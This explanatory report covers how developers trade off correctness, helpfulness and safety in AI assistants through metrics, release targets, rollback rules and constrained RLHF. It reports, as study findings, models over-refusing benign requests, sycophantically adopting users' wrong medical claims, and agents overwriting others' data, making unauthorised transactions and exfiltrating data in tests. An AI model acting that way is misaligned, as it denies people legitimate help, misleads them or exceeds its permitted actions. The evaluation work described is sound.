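# Trading off correctness, helpfulness and safety in AI assistants: setting targets, alert thresholds and rollback rules

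## What is being tuned, and why the goals conflict

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are two widely used examples. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained first to predict text, using a very large body of writing, and then to behave like an assistant. Developers keep revising an assistant after its launch, and any revision can change how often its answers are right, how useful they are and how often they do harm.

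Developers cannot always improve correctness, helpfulness and safety together. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes empowering users and preventing serious harm among its aims, and acknowledges that its aims can conflict. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the corresponding document for Claude, says that the vast majority of interactions are everyday coding, writing and analysis, where the goals do not conflict. Questions about medicines are harder because both a wrong answer and a refusal can injure someone.

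### What an update can change

The most fundamental change is to the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each major update to ChatGPT involves new post-training, the stage that follows the model's training on raw text. OpenAI trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then scores responses the model writes and adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Putting more weight on avoiding harm can make the model refuse harmless requests too.

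Editing the system prompt is quicker than training the model. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the assistant receives before the user's first message, and changes to it take effect without any training. A line such as "refer all questions about medicines to a pharmacist" would probably reduce the number of wrong doses the assistant gives, but also the number of useful answers. Businesses that build products on Claude can use the system prompt to restrict or adjust its default behaviour, within limits that Anthropic sets.

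Developers can also adjust a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks requests or responses and can block them. A stricter filter blocks more harmful responses but also more acceptable ones.

Default settings are also tuned. Many assistants can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the reasoning-effort setting controls how much they do this. Its effect on the balance between goals is less clear. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons first, complied on 89% of test prompts, and GPT-5 Instant, which does not, complied on 82%. The gap was smaller for a later pair, at 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. These are separate models rather than one model at two settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests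 how models handle conflicts between operational goals and harm to people, extra reasoning could shift the balance, but the effect varied across models.

The result depends on which part of the assistant is tuned, as well as on the aim. *PsychoSafe* (2026) compared two ways to produce refusals that draw on psychological practice, using 500 safety-relevant queries. A new prompt improved the quality of refusals by 28.1% over a generic baseline and preserved performance on other tasks. Further training on examples produced near-perfect refusal rates, but made the responses less relevant to what the person had written.

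### Three goals, in words and in counts

Correctness is whether what the assistant says or does is right. Helpfulness is whether the response does what the user legitimately needed. Safety is whether the response avoids output or actions that the developer's policy rules out as harmful. (Anthropic's phrase "broadly safe" has another meaning: not undermining human oversight of AI.)

To measure correctness, helpfulness or safety, a developer needs a set of requests, a rule for judging each response, and a grader, the person or model that applies the rule. Correctness is then the share of answers that match a reference answer, pass a test or satisfy an expert. Safety is the share of responses that stay within the policy, and developers often measure it on requests chosen to provoke a breach. Helpfulness is harder to measure because nobody has written down what each user needed. Developers can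 ask graders to judge it, or they can measure one part of it, such as over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the policy allows or hedging needlessly in the answer.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 openly downloadable models with two such counts:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | benign prompt)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe response | toxic prompt)

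If a model refuses 40 of 1,000 benign prompts, its over-refusal rate is 4%. If it responds unsafely to 5 of 500 toxic prompts, its harmful compliance rate is 1%. A plain refusal rate is a poor measure of safety because it combines benign and toxic prompts in one denominator. If a tenth of all requests are harmful, a model that refuses all of them and nothing else has a refusal rate of 10%, but so does a model that fulfils all of them and refuses the same number of harmless requests.

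A developer can turn a whole written policy into a count in the same way. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 test prompts, each with a short note on what compliance means in that case. A grader model scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Lowering the cut-off to 5 could raise the pass rate but not reduce it, even if the assistant stayed the same. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of the company's announcements, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. Pass rates from before and after that revision therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

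The three goals also overlap, and a careless grading rule will count one fault twice or not at all. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found double counting in ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an assistant works with simulated tools and a grader scores safety and helpfulness separately. The original helpfulness score depended, in essence, on whether the assistant had completed the task safely. After Plaut deleted every reference to safety from the helpfulness instructions, the two scores had almost no correlation across his training data. A wrong medication dose is a fault that a grading rule can miss entirely. OpenAI classifies it as an execution error, separate from the harm that comes from obeying a harmful instruction, and a grader who looks only for forbidden content will pass it.

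User approval is a fourth quantity, distinct from helpfulness. It is the easiest to collect, since users click a thumbs-up or pick the response they prefer. OpenAI lists whether answers are helpful and whether users like them as separate things that reward signals should capture. Anthropic says helpfulness does not mean "pleasing the user", and wants Claude to consider people's final goals and wellbeing as well as their immediate desires. The difference between approval and helpfulness is clearest when a user is mistaken but wants to be told they are right.

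### A parent asks about paracetamol

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol syrup to give their child for a fever, and includes the child's age and weight and the syrup's strength. The policy allows the question, and a pharmacist could confirm the right answer. The table compares five responses. For the last one, the parent has also guessed a dose that is too high.

| Response | Correctness | Helpfulness | Safety | Likely approval |
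|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and full | Serves | Serves | Serves | High |
| Correct, but buried in warnings | Serves | Partly fails: the parent may miss or distrust the figure | Serves | Low |
| Refusal | No answer to mark | Fails | No harmful output, but the parent may guess | Low |
| Confident and wrong | Fails | Fails | May contain nothing forbidden, yet could injure the child | High at first |
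| Agrees with the parent's wrong guess | Fails | Fails | As above | High at first |

The full answer itself contains a warning. *MedPRESS* (2026), which tests whether models give way to insistent patients, includes a user who wants to take two medicines that both contain paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US). It treats declining to endorse this as the safe answer, because an accidental overdose can cause severe liver injury. A parent who also has a cold remedy at home needs to know that. A fourth reminder to consult a professional adds little and pushes the dose further down the screen. OpenAI evidently regards surplus caveats as a defect, since Releasebot lists fewer of them among the improvements in a March 2026 ChatGPT update.

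A refusal doesn't add to a count of harmful outputs, but it leaves the parent with a feverish child, a bottle of syrup and no guidance. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". In Plaut's starker example, someone asks an assistant to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be among the least safe things it can do.

The last two answers may be identical word for word but have different causes. A model that doesn't know the right dose will get it wrong whoever asks, whereas a model that follows the parent's lead might have answered correctly if the parent hadn't mentioned the guess. A developer can tell which happened by asking the question with and without the guess. The tone of the answer doesn't show the cause. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), another study of medical questions, instructs its grader to ignore agreeable wording and check whether the substance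 of the answer matches the user's false claim.

This failure is common enough to plan for. In *The Patient Is Always Right*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and had a simulated patient insist on a wrong diagnosis over three turns, without adding any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one. The two current consumer models in the test had lower rates on these close errors, 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. However, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, more often to a third diagnosis than to the patient's. These rates do not transfer directly to the parent's case above, which involves dosing and no repeated pressure. But most of the changes came after the first push, and a worried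 parent is likely to offer a plausible wrong guess. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 revision of the Model Spec that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which bears on such guesses.

### The best available compromises

Only the first row of the table serves every goal. A developer who could get that answer every time would face no trade-off, but in practice each version of an assistant produces some mixture of the five kinds of answer. A version is on the Pareto frontier if every available alternative that improves one goal worsens another. If a version is not on the frontier, the developer can switch to one that improves at least one goal without worsening any other.

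Five of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited show how this works. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | On the frontier of these five? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | Yes |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | No |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | No |

Qwen beats both Llama and Airavata on both measures, so nobody who cared only about these two rates would pick either of them. That leaves DeepSeek, Qwen and Falcon on the frontier, and any of the three is defensible, depending on how a developer weighs over-refusal against harmful compliance. Moving from DeepSeek to Qwen adds about half a percentage point of over-refusal and removes almost 30 points of harmful compliance. Moving from Qwen to Falcon adds 8.67 points of over-refusal and removes only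 0.16 points of harmful compliance. If an assistant received 1,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that only look risky, like those in this test, the move from Qwen to Falcon would mean 867 more refusals and between one and two fewer unsafe responses, or roughly 540 refusals for each unsafe response avoided. That would be a terrible trade-off for questions about children's medicines, but a developer might well accept it for requests for instructions on making a nerve agent.

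These models are small and well behind the leading assistants of 2026. The smallest differences are not very reliable, because Al Hasan and Biswas's two grader models disagreed substantially about harmful compliance, though hardly at all about over-refusal.

It is still unclear how much of the conflict is unavoidable. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, says these trade-offs "are poorly understood". This is partly because safety and performance both have many dimensions, and the trade-off may differ between an assistant for doctors and one that answers lay people's medical questions. The survey also reports mixed evidence on whether the trade-offs are fundamental. One training method had improved both harmlessness and performance, while other researchers argued that real safety would require sacrificing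 a good deal of performance. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) argued that an assistant can become more harmless without becoming less helpful.

Newer measurements give mixed evidence of a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03), so a more cautious model is not reliably safer. Plaut retrained four models for safety, for helpfulness and for both, in various orders. The results fell close to a single downward line (R² = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect fit), with gains on one score matched by losses on the other. The two findings are compatible because models from different developers differ in overall quality, which can hide a trade-off that each developer still faces when adjusting its own model. Plaut's line also may not be the best achievable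 trade-off. His training data included behaviour that scored well on both goals, such as gathering information first and then offering the user clear options, but the models did not learn it. He used one fairly basic method and acknowledges that methods designed for several goals at once might do better.

### From a metric to a rollback

Once a developer has settled on a compromise, keeping the assistant there takes several connected decisions. In the medication example, with invented figures, the metric is the share of answers that match a pharmacist's reference. The target is the value the developer commits to keep, say 98% each month for adult users writing in English. A release gate applies the target to a new version before launch, so a candidate that scores 96% on the test questions is not released. After launch, graders check a sample of live answers. If the share falls to the alert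 threshold, perhaps 97%, someone gets a message or an automatic action starts. If the drop is real and the update caused it, a rollback returns users to the earlier version.

A poor metric undermines every step that depends on it. If the developer used thumbs-up clicks instead of the pharmacist's reference, the answer that endorses the parent's wrong guess could pass the gate and set off no alert. Even a good metric does little if the developer doesn't let a bad result stop anything. In May 2025, OpenAI said that its safety evaluations could block a launch, while it used tests for hallucination (confident invention of facts) mostly to track progress. It committed to treating hallucination and other behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch too.

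## Choosing metrics and writing the targets down

Before choosing a metric, a developer needs to list the good and the harm that the assistant could do. AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business for teams that build AI products, shows how to turn this list into a target. Teams first describe the use, then assess its benefits and risks for each group of people involved, then define release criteria, which are clear, testable conditions for calling a system ready. They build the test data after that. This order makes sense because a team that starts from the data it already has will tend to write targets for whatever those data can measure.

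AWS offers these steps as considerations rather than requirements. It wrote the lens for products with one specific use and says it is not aimed at general-purpose systems. The developer of a general assistant can still follow the steps, but needs to repeat them for each important use, because an average over all traffic can hide failures in rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is about a child's medicine and the assistant gets half of those wrong, overall correctness falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

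For that use, the benefit is a correct dose, explained in words a tired parent can follow. The harms include an overdose, a dose too small to work, and no answer at all.

### Metric, population, grader and unit

For each item on the list, the developer fixes a metric, a population of requests, a grader and a unit. Changing any of them can change the result even if the assistant stays the same.

The choice of metric can decide which of two models looks better. HealthBench is a public test of how well models answer health questions. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy its grading criteria, so OpenAI also reports scores adjusted for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives raw scores of 58.4 for GPT-5.5 and 55.6 for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After the adjustment, Sol leads by 57.0 to 56.5. A developer who thinks short answers serve users better should use the adjusted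 score, but should make that choice before seeing the results.

The population of prompts can matter even more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two failure rates for Sol on sexual content. Sol broke the policy about 5% of the time on difficult prompts, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also had Sol regenerate the last reply in a roughly representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and from those replies it forecast a rate of 0.07%. Anyone who compared the 5% with a target meant for ordinary traffic would badly misjudge the model.

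The unit, whether turns or conversations, needs the same care. OpenAI forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with Sol would break its harassment policy. If a conversation had ten turns and the violations were independent, that would be about 86 in every 100,000 conversations. Harassment alone would then use up about 86% of a limit of 0.10% per conversation, but only about 9% of the same limit per turn.

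The choice of grader matters most for safety. Al Hasan and Biswas used two graders, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, which agreed far less about harmful compliance (r = 0.356) than about over-refusal (r = 0.990). For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with the Llama grader and 1.12% with the Qwen grader. If a developer had set a limit of 0.10%, the model would be just over it with the Llama grader but at about eleven times the limit with the Qwen grader. One of the researchers read 50 cases where the graders disagreed, and agreed with the Llama grader in 47 and the Qwen grader in 41. Those figures add up to more than 50, so some of the disagreements must have been scored as agreements, perhaps because the scoring merged two of the three labels. The check is therefore weak evidence for preferring either grader.

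Even over-refusal needs a written cut-off. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a grading scale on which 1 is a direct answer, 3 is a plain refusal and 5 is a response that refuses even safe related requests, scolds the user or ends the conversation. Step 2 covers hedged and partial answers, but also responses that decline the exact request and offer a useful safe alternative, so a developer who wants to count needless hedging would have to split it in two. Al Hasan and Biswas's graders had only three labels (refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance), so they would probably have labelled an answer buried in warnings as safe compliance.

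### Measuring refusals and harmful compliance together

Researchers began testing for over-refusal because models were reacting to words rather than requests. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and found that several leading models of the time refused many of them. It attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. Llama 2, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) on the grounds that it could not help harm a living being. System prompts changed this behaviour, but did not consistently make models adequately safe without being overcautious. *OR-Bench* followed in 2024 with a larger collection of borderline prompts that look harmful but are not.

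An assistant can achieve a low over-refusal rate by answering everything, so that rate means little without a harmful compliance rate beside it. Al Hasan and Biswas's 2026 audit measured both rates on prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest, ToxiGen (which contains hate speech about various groups) and BOLD (mostly harmless prompts derived from Wikipedia), and collected over 7.1 million responses. The correlation between the two rates was near zero, but the differences between the four test sets matter at least as much when setting a target. The table gives over-refusal rates for four of the models.

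| Model | BOLD | XSTest | OR-Bench | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.03% | 0.44% | 0.80% | 3.32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.80% | 4.22% | 11.12% | 17.08% |
| Teuken-7B | 1.91% | 11.11% | 4.62% | 32.28% |
| Airavata-7B | 0.62% | 1.56% | 40.70% | 50.04% |

A target of "at most 1% over-refusal" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt set, because over-refusal rates vary from one set to another. Qwen would meet a 1% target on three of the sets but miss it on ToxiGen. Airavata refuses fewer harmless prompts than Llama on XSTest but nearly four times as many on OR-Bench.

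Averages over a whole test set also hide differences between groups of people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata's harmful compliance rate on ToxiGen was 4.22% overall and 8.99% for prompts about mental disability. A developer that cares about such gaps needs a separate target for each group.

AI companies now commonly publish both rates. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of policy-breaking requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, and reported refusals of benign requests separately. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called that test saturated and focused instead on benign refusals, which were 0.23% for Opus 4.5, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. It still described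 this as acceptable because the test prompts all touched on sensitive topics. Anthropic found a similar tradeoff in its coding tool, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Making a model safer doesn't have to make it less helpful. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and gives more help on legitimate ones. Both companies ran these tests themselves, so the results are stronger evidence of a developer improving on its own earlier models than of one company's assistant being safer than another's.

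### Objectives, guardrails and diagnostics

A developer that tracks thirty metrics will nearly always find that some have improved and others have worsened, so it needs to state beforehand which ones it will use to decide on a release. Companies that test website changes faced this problem long before AI assistants, and they usually handle it by giving each metric a role.

Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes four kinds of metric. Overall evaluation criteria, which this section calls objectives, measure what the product is meant to achieve. Guardrail metrics cover things the team doesn't want to make worse but doesn't necessarily expect to improve, such as page load time. Diagnostic metrics help explain why an objective changed. Data quality metrics show whether the other metrics can be trusted. Dmitriev and colleagues' *A dirty dozen* (2017), also from Microsoft,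 says that a product should ideally have just one objective. Spotify's *Lesson 2* uses "diagnostic" differently, for metrics that check whether an experiment ran correctly, which Microsoft would call data quality metrics.

Data quality deserves more attention than it gets. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores almost three weeks after launch because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A developer that had used the original scores as a release criterion would have based its decision on wrong numbers.

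From here on, this report uses an invented assistant to show what a finished set of targets might look like. The assistant handles 10 million conversations a day. To keep the arithmetic simple, each rate is a share of all conversations, including the few in which the user asks for something harmful.

| Metric | What counts | Grader | Role | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The conversation ends with a right answer | Grader model, checked by experts | Objective | At least 90% |
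| Over-refusal | The assistant refuses or needlessly hedges an allowed request | Grader model with a written cut-off | Guardrail | At most 1% |
| Unsafe responses | At least one response breaks the safety policy | Two grader models, with a person to settle disagreements | Guardrail | At most 0.10% |
| Answer length | Average number of characters | None needed | Diagnostic | None |

Safety is a guardrail, so failing the safety threshold can block a release even if it scores well on the objective. Correctness also has a minimum, so a very safe model that answers few questions correctly can't pass.

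It helps to turn the percentages into counts before anyone agrees to them. Each day, these targets allow a million conversations without a right answer, 100,000 over-refusals and 10,000 unsafe responses. People who readily accept "99.9% safe" may hesitate at 10,000 unsafe responses a day, and they should debate that target before launch. They might also want to know what kinds of response make up the 10,000, because a gory passage in a horror story and help with planning an attack each count as one. A serious developer would therefore set much lower limits for the worst categories.

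### Where to set the bar

The 0.10% limit in the example is an absolute rate. MLCommons, an industry consortium, also uses an absolute rate in its AILuminate safety benchmark, where the top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of responses violate the benchmark's standards. An absolute rate is easy to check and doesn't loosen when a competitor gets worse. But it misleads when the test changes, since harder prompts or a stricter grader can turn a pass into a failure. It also doesn't account for what models can achieve. If the best available model has a rate of 0.5%, a limit of 0.10% will block every release until someone raises it. And if every candidate scores over 99% on a saturated test, a 99% bar no longer distinguishes good candidates from bad ones.

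Requiring a new version to be no worse than its predecessor avoids guessing what is achievable. "No worse" has to include a statistical margin, covered in the section on testing candidates, so small losses can add up over several releases. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, the share of responses that stayed within policy was 0.975 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.971 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 0.940 for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 0.934 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that let each release lose up to 0.04 would have passed each later model, although the failure rate rose from 2.5% to 6.6%. OpenAI notes that these scores vary somewhat from run to run, so part of the decline may be noise. A developer can guard against this drift by also comparing each candidate with the best version it has released.

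Whether a new model looks better or worse depends on which predecessor the developer compares it with. On harmless ToxiGen prompts, Al Hasan and Biswas measured over-refusal of 6.62% for Llama-2-7B, 17.08% for Llama-3-8B and 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B over-refused about half as often as Llama-3-8B, but more often than Llama-2-7B.

Comparing a new version with its predecessor can also make the new version look better than it is. If developers collect test prompts by looking for the old model's failures, the old model will do badly on them, and an equally good new model that fails on different prompts will score higher. The comparison is fair only if developers choose prompts without targeting either model's failures and have the same graders score both models.

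The same result can pass an absolute bar and fail a predecessor bar. OpenAI forecast that Sol would raise the rate of disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%, a 40% increase that was statistically significant by its own test. It concluded that the absolute rate was low and that the model met its "safety bar". A strict no-worse rule would have flagged the change. OpenAI's judgement seems reasonable for a single release, but three 40% increases in a row would raise the rate from 0.05% to about 0.14%.

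The remaining kind of bar is whether the assistant is better than what people would otherwise use. For the parent with the bottle of syrup, that might be the leaflet in the box, a search engine, a rival assistant or a pharmacist. This comparison arguably matters most, because it measures the difference a release makes to people's lives. It is also the hardest to make, because the alternative differs from user to user. An assistant that beats a late-night web search may still be worse than the pharmacist some parents would have phoned. An assistant can also clear this bar without being safe, if the alternative is a careless rival.

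MLCommons uses a rough version of this comparison for AILuminate's lower grades. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines the reference as the safety of the best publicly available open-source models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (small, by current standards). A system with between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference gets "Good", and one with more than three times as many gets "Poor". A relative grade like this can change even if the system stays the same. If an assistant and the reference both had a violation rate of 1%, the assistant would get "Good", but a new reference at 0.3% would lower its grade to "Poor". If every developer measured itself only against the others, they could also all get worse together without missing a target.

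None of the three is enough alone. An absolute limit for the most serious harms and a no-worse rule for everything else together cover many of the gaps. An occasional comparison with the alternatives would show whether the limits are too strict or too lax.

### Three candidates and three rules

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant has trained three candidates. The score in the fourth column is correctness minus over-refusal minus 20 times the unsafe rate, all in percentage points.

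| Candidate | Correctness | Over-refusal | Unsafe responses | Weighted score | Meets every target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 0.5% | 0.13% | 90.9 | No: too many unsafe responses |
| B | 92% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 89.3 | Yes |
| C | 89% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 86.4 | No: misses correctness and over-refusal |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, since each step towards fewer unsafe responses reduces correctness somewhat and adds refusals. The measurements alone therefore can't determine which to choose. The choice is A under the weighted sum, B under the targets, and C under a rule that puts safety first and uses the other goals only to break ties.

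The weighted sum assumes that every goal can be traded for every other at a fixed rate. A weight of 20 means that avoiding one unsafe response is worth giving up 20 right answers, whether the assistant produces ten unsafe responses a day or ten thousand. The formula also counts over-refusals twice, because a refused request doesn't count as a right answer and is also subtracted from the score. A weighted sum makes the weight explicit, so anyone can dispute it. But few people can say why the weight should be 20, and here the choice depends on it. A scores highest at any weight below 60, B between 60 and about 68, and C above that.

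Setting targets as constraints assumes that gains elsewhere can't make up for a missed target and that exceeding a target has no value. Neither assumption is literally true. An unsafe rate of 0.101% is hardly different from 0.099%, yet only the first blocks a release. Constraints also imply a trade-off between correctness and safety, even though they don't state it. Choosing B over A means about 200,000 fewer right answers and 4,000 fewer unsafe responses a day, so the developer gives up about 50 right answers for each unsafe response it avoids. The developer may well be happy with that ratio, but it should know what it is.

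Several candidates may also meet the constraints, or none may. If the unsafe limit were 0.13%, both A and B would pass, and the developer would use the objective to choose A. AWS describes a decision of this form in *Consider trade-offs between release criteria*. When privacy and accuracy compete, a team may insist on its privacy requirements and accept lower accuracy, but only "within acceptable bounds".

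Under the safety-first ordering, no gain in correctness or helpfulness can make up for any increase in unsafe responses. Each day, C gives 6,000 fewer unsafe responses than B, but also 300,000 fewer right answers and 110,000 more over-refusals. Applied literally, the rule would rank an assistant that refused everything above all three candidates. Correctness and helpfulness would almost never affect the choice, because they only break ties in the unsafe-response rate, and two measured rates are hardly ever exactly equal.

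Treating small differences in safety as ties can leave the developer with no winner. Suppose unsafe rates within 0.07 points of each other count as equal. Then A beats B and B beats C on correctness. But A and C differ by 0.10 points, so C beats A on safety, and every candidate loses to another.

For most assistants, constraints with one objective are probably the best default. They produce a clear answer, prevent a large gain in one area from excusing a serious failure in another, and can be understood by people outside the technical team. A strict ordering makes more sense for a narrow class of catastrophic harms, where a developer would give up a great deal of usefulness to avoid one more case. A weighted sum works well for trading off minor faults, such as accepting slightly longer answers to make them slightly more complete.

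### What a combined score can hide

A combined score can stay the same while one of its components gets worse. OpenAI tested whether its models could finish a task on a computer without overwriting changes and data that the testers had planted there. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83. Both scored 0.44 on the combined measure, which requires the model to avoid overwrites and complete the task correctly.

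If these scores are shares of the same tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on half of the tasks in which it avoided overwriting anything (0.44 ÷ 0.88), and Sol succeeded on about 53% of them (0.44 ÷ 0.83). Sol overwrote other people's data more often, in 17% of tasks rather than 12%, but the success score stayed at 0.44 because Sol did slightly better on the remaining tasks. A team tracking only that score would miss the increase in lost work. OpenAI published both scores and acknowledged the small drop from 0.88 to 0.83. It explained that it had launched earlier models with extra cautious prompting, whereas it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without it.

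The weighted sum for the invented assistant has the same fault. A new version of A with 95% correctness, 0.5% over-refusal and 0.18% unsafe responses would again score 90.9, even though it would give 5,000 more unsafe responses a day.

The remedy is to report the parts separately and give each important one its own limit. OpenAI did the first of these in the Astra card, which reports seven kinds of unwanted outcome in simulated office work as well as an overall rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate was 18.8%, but its rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%. Giving Astra a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval reduced its overall rate from 3.4% to 3.0%, while its rate of data exfiltration (sending private data where it shouldn't go) rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. That rise is small enough to be chance, but a developer who saw only the overall rate wouldn't have known to check whether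 exfiltration had got worse.

### Recording who accepted what

The last step is to write the decision down. AWS recommends mapping which metrics conflict, for example in a matrix, then setting a limit on each and recording the final thresholds, the conflicts and the reason for each trade-off. NIST, the US standards agency, adds that developers should document how they chose their metrics and include those they considered but didn't use. This helps because a team that has listed thumbs-up clicks as "considered and rejected" will find it harder to bring them back when they favour the candidate it likes. For some systems, the law also requires developers to define their metrics before testing.

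For the invented assistant, the entry might read as follows:

> We are releasing B instead of A because A exceeds the 0.10% limit on unsafe responses. We expect B to give about 200,000 fewer right answers a day, 40,000 of them because of over-refusals, and about 4,000 fewer unsafe responses. We considered raising the limit to 0.13% and decided against it. The head of product and the head of safety accepted this decision. We will review the limit if two candidates in a row fail it.

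The names matter because one group often benefits from a trade-off while another deals with the problems it causes. A product team may get credit for correctness while a safety team is held responsible for unsafe responses. Either team could set a target that suits itself if nobody else has to agree.

Sometimes no candidate meets every target. Without B, the developer would be left with A, which is too unsafe, and C, which is too often wrong or unhelpful. AWS's *Address unmet release criteria* advises teams to choose a strategy for each unmet criterion, document the limitations they cannot fully address, and have stakeholders review whether the release is still justified. The developer could keep the current version, or release A only for uses in which unsafe responses are rare. It could also change the target, which is sometimes right because the original number may have been a guess. The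 record should then show the old target, the new one and the result the team had seen before changing it.

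## Building the trade-off into training

Training determines which finished candidates the developer can choose from when applying the rules in the previous section. The developer has to make the same trade-offs earlier, during training, by setting numbers in a configuration file that people outside the training team may never see.

### Turning several scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning is the stage of post-training that makes high-scoring responses more likely. People can't score millions of responses, so developers usually train a second neural network, called a reward model, on a smaller set of human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. In the standard version, if one response scores a point higher than another, the reward model gives it about a 73% chance of being preferred. A two-point gap raises that to about 88%. Developers also penalise the assistant for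 moving too far from its starting version. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Most of these algorithms need one number per response. A developer with separate scores for helpfulness and harm therefore has to combine them, most simply as a weighted sum:

reward = helpfulness − ν × harm

Suppose a request looks risky but is legitimate. A full answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, while a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and −1 for harm. With a weight of ν on harm, the full answer earns 3 − ν and the refusal earns ν, so training favours the full answer if ν is below 1.5 and the refusal if ν is above it. Measurement can't show whether ν should be above or below 1.5, because that depends on how much help the developer would give up to avoid a given amount of harm and on who should bear the burden. A high ν mostly burdens people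 with legitimate questions about medicines or weapons, while a low ν mostly burdens the people whom a misused answer might injure.

The choice is harder because reward points measure how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. The gap in scores can be large when nearly everyone notices that a response is slightly rude, and small when most graders overlook a dangerous error in a dose. A weight of 2 therefore doesn't mean that harm matters twice as much as help.

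A developer can avoid choosing ν by asking graders which response is better overall, but then each grader applies their own weight. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that graders agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they ranked the two separately, but 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. A single label also makes the weight hard to change later, because the developer would have to collect new labels under different instructions.

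### A limit instead of a weight

Safe RLHF replaces the fixed weight with a limit on harm. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, believe they were the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning, an older set of methods for maximising one quantity while keeping another within bounds. They train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. In the notation of a later paper, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the objective is:

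maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response, E is the average over prompts and responses, and d is the limit. In words, the model should be as helpful as possible while its average harm stays at or below d. (Dai and colleagues write the limit with the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the method.)

To train towards this objective, they turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier, λ, which is never negative:

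L = E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

Training alternates between two steps. One adjusts the model to increase L. The other adjusts the multiplier:

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (E[C] − d)

The constant α sets the size of each step. While average harm is above the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises, so harm counts for more in the next adjustment of the model. Once average harm is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again.

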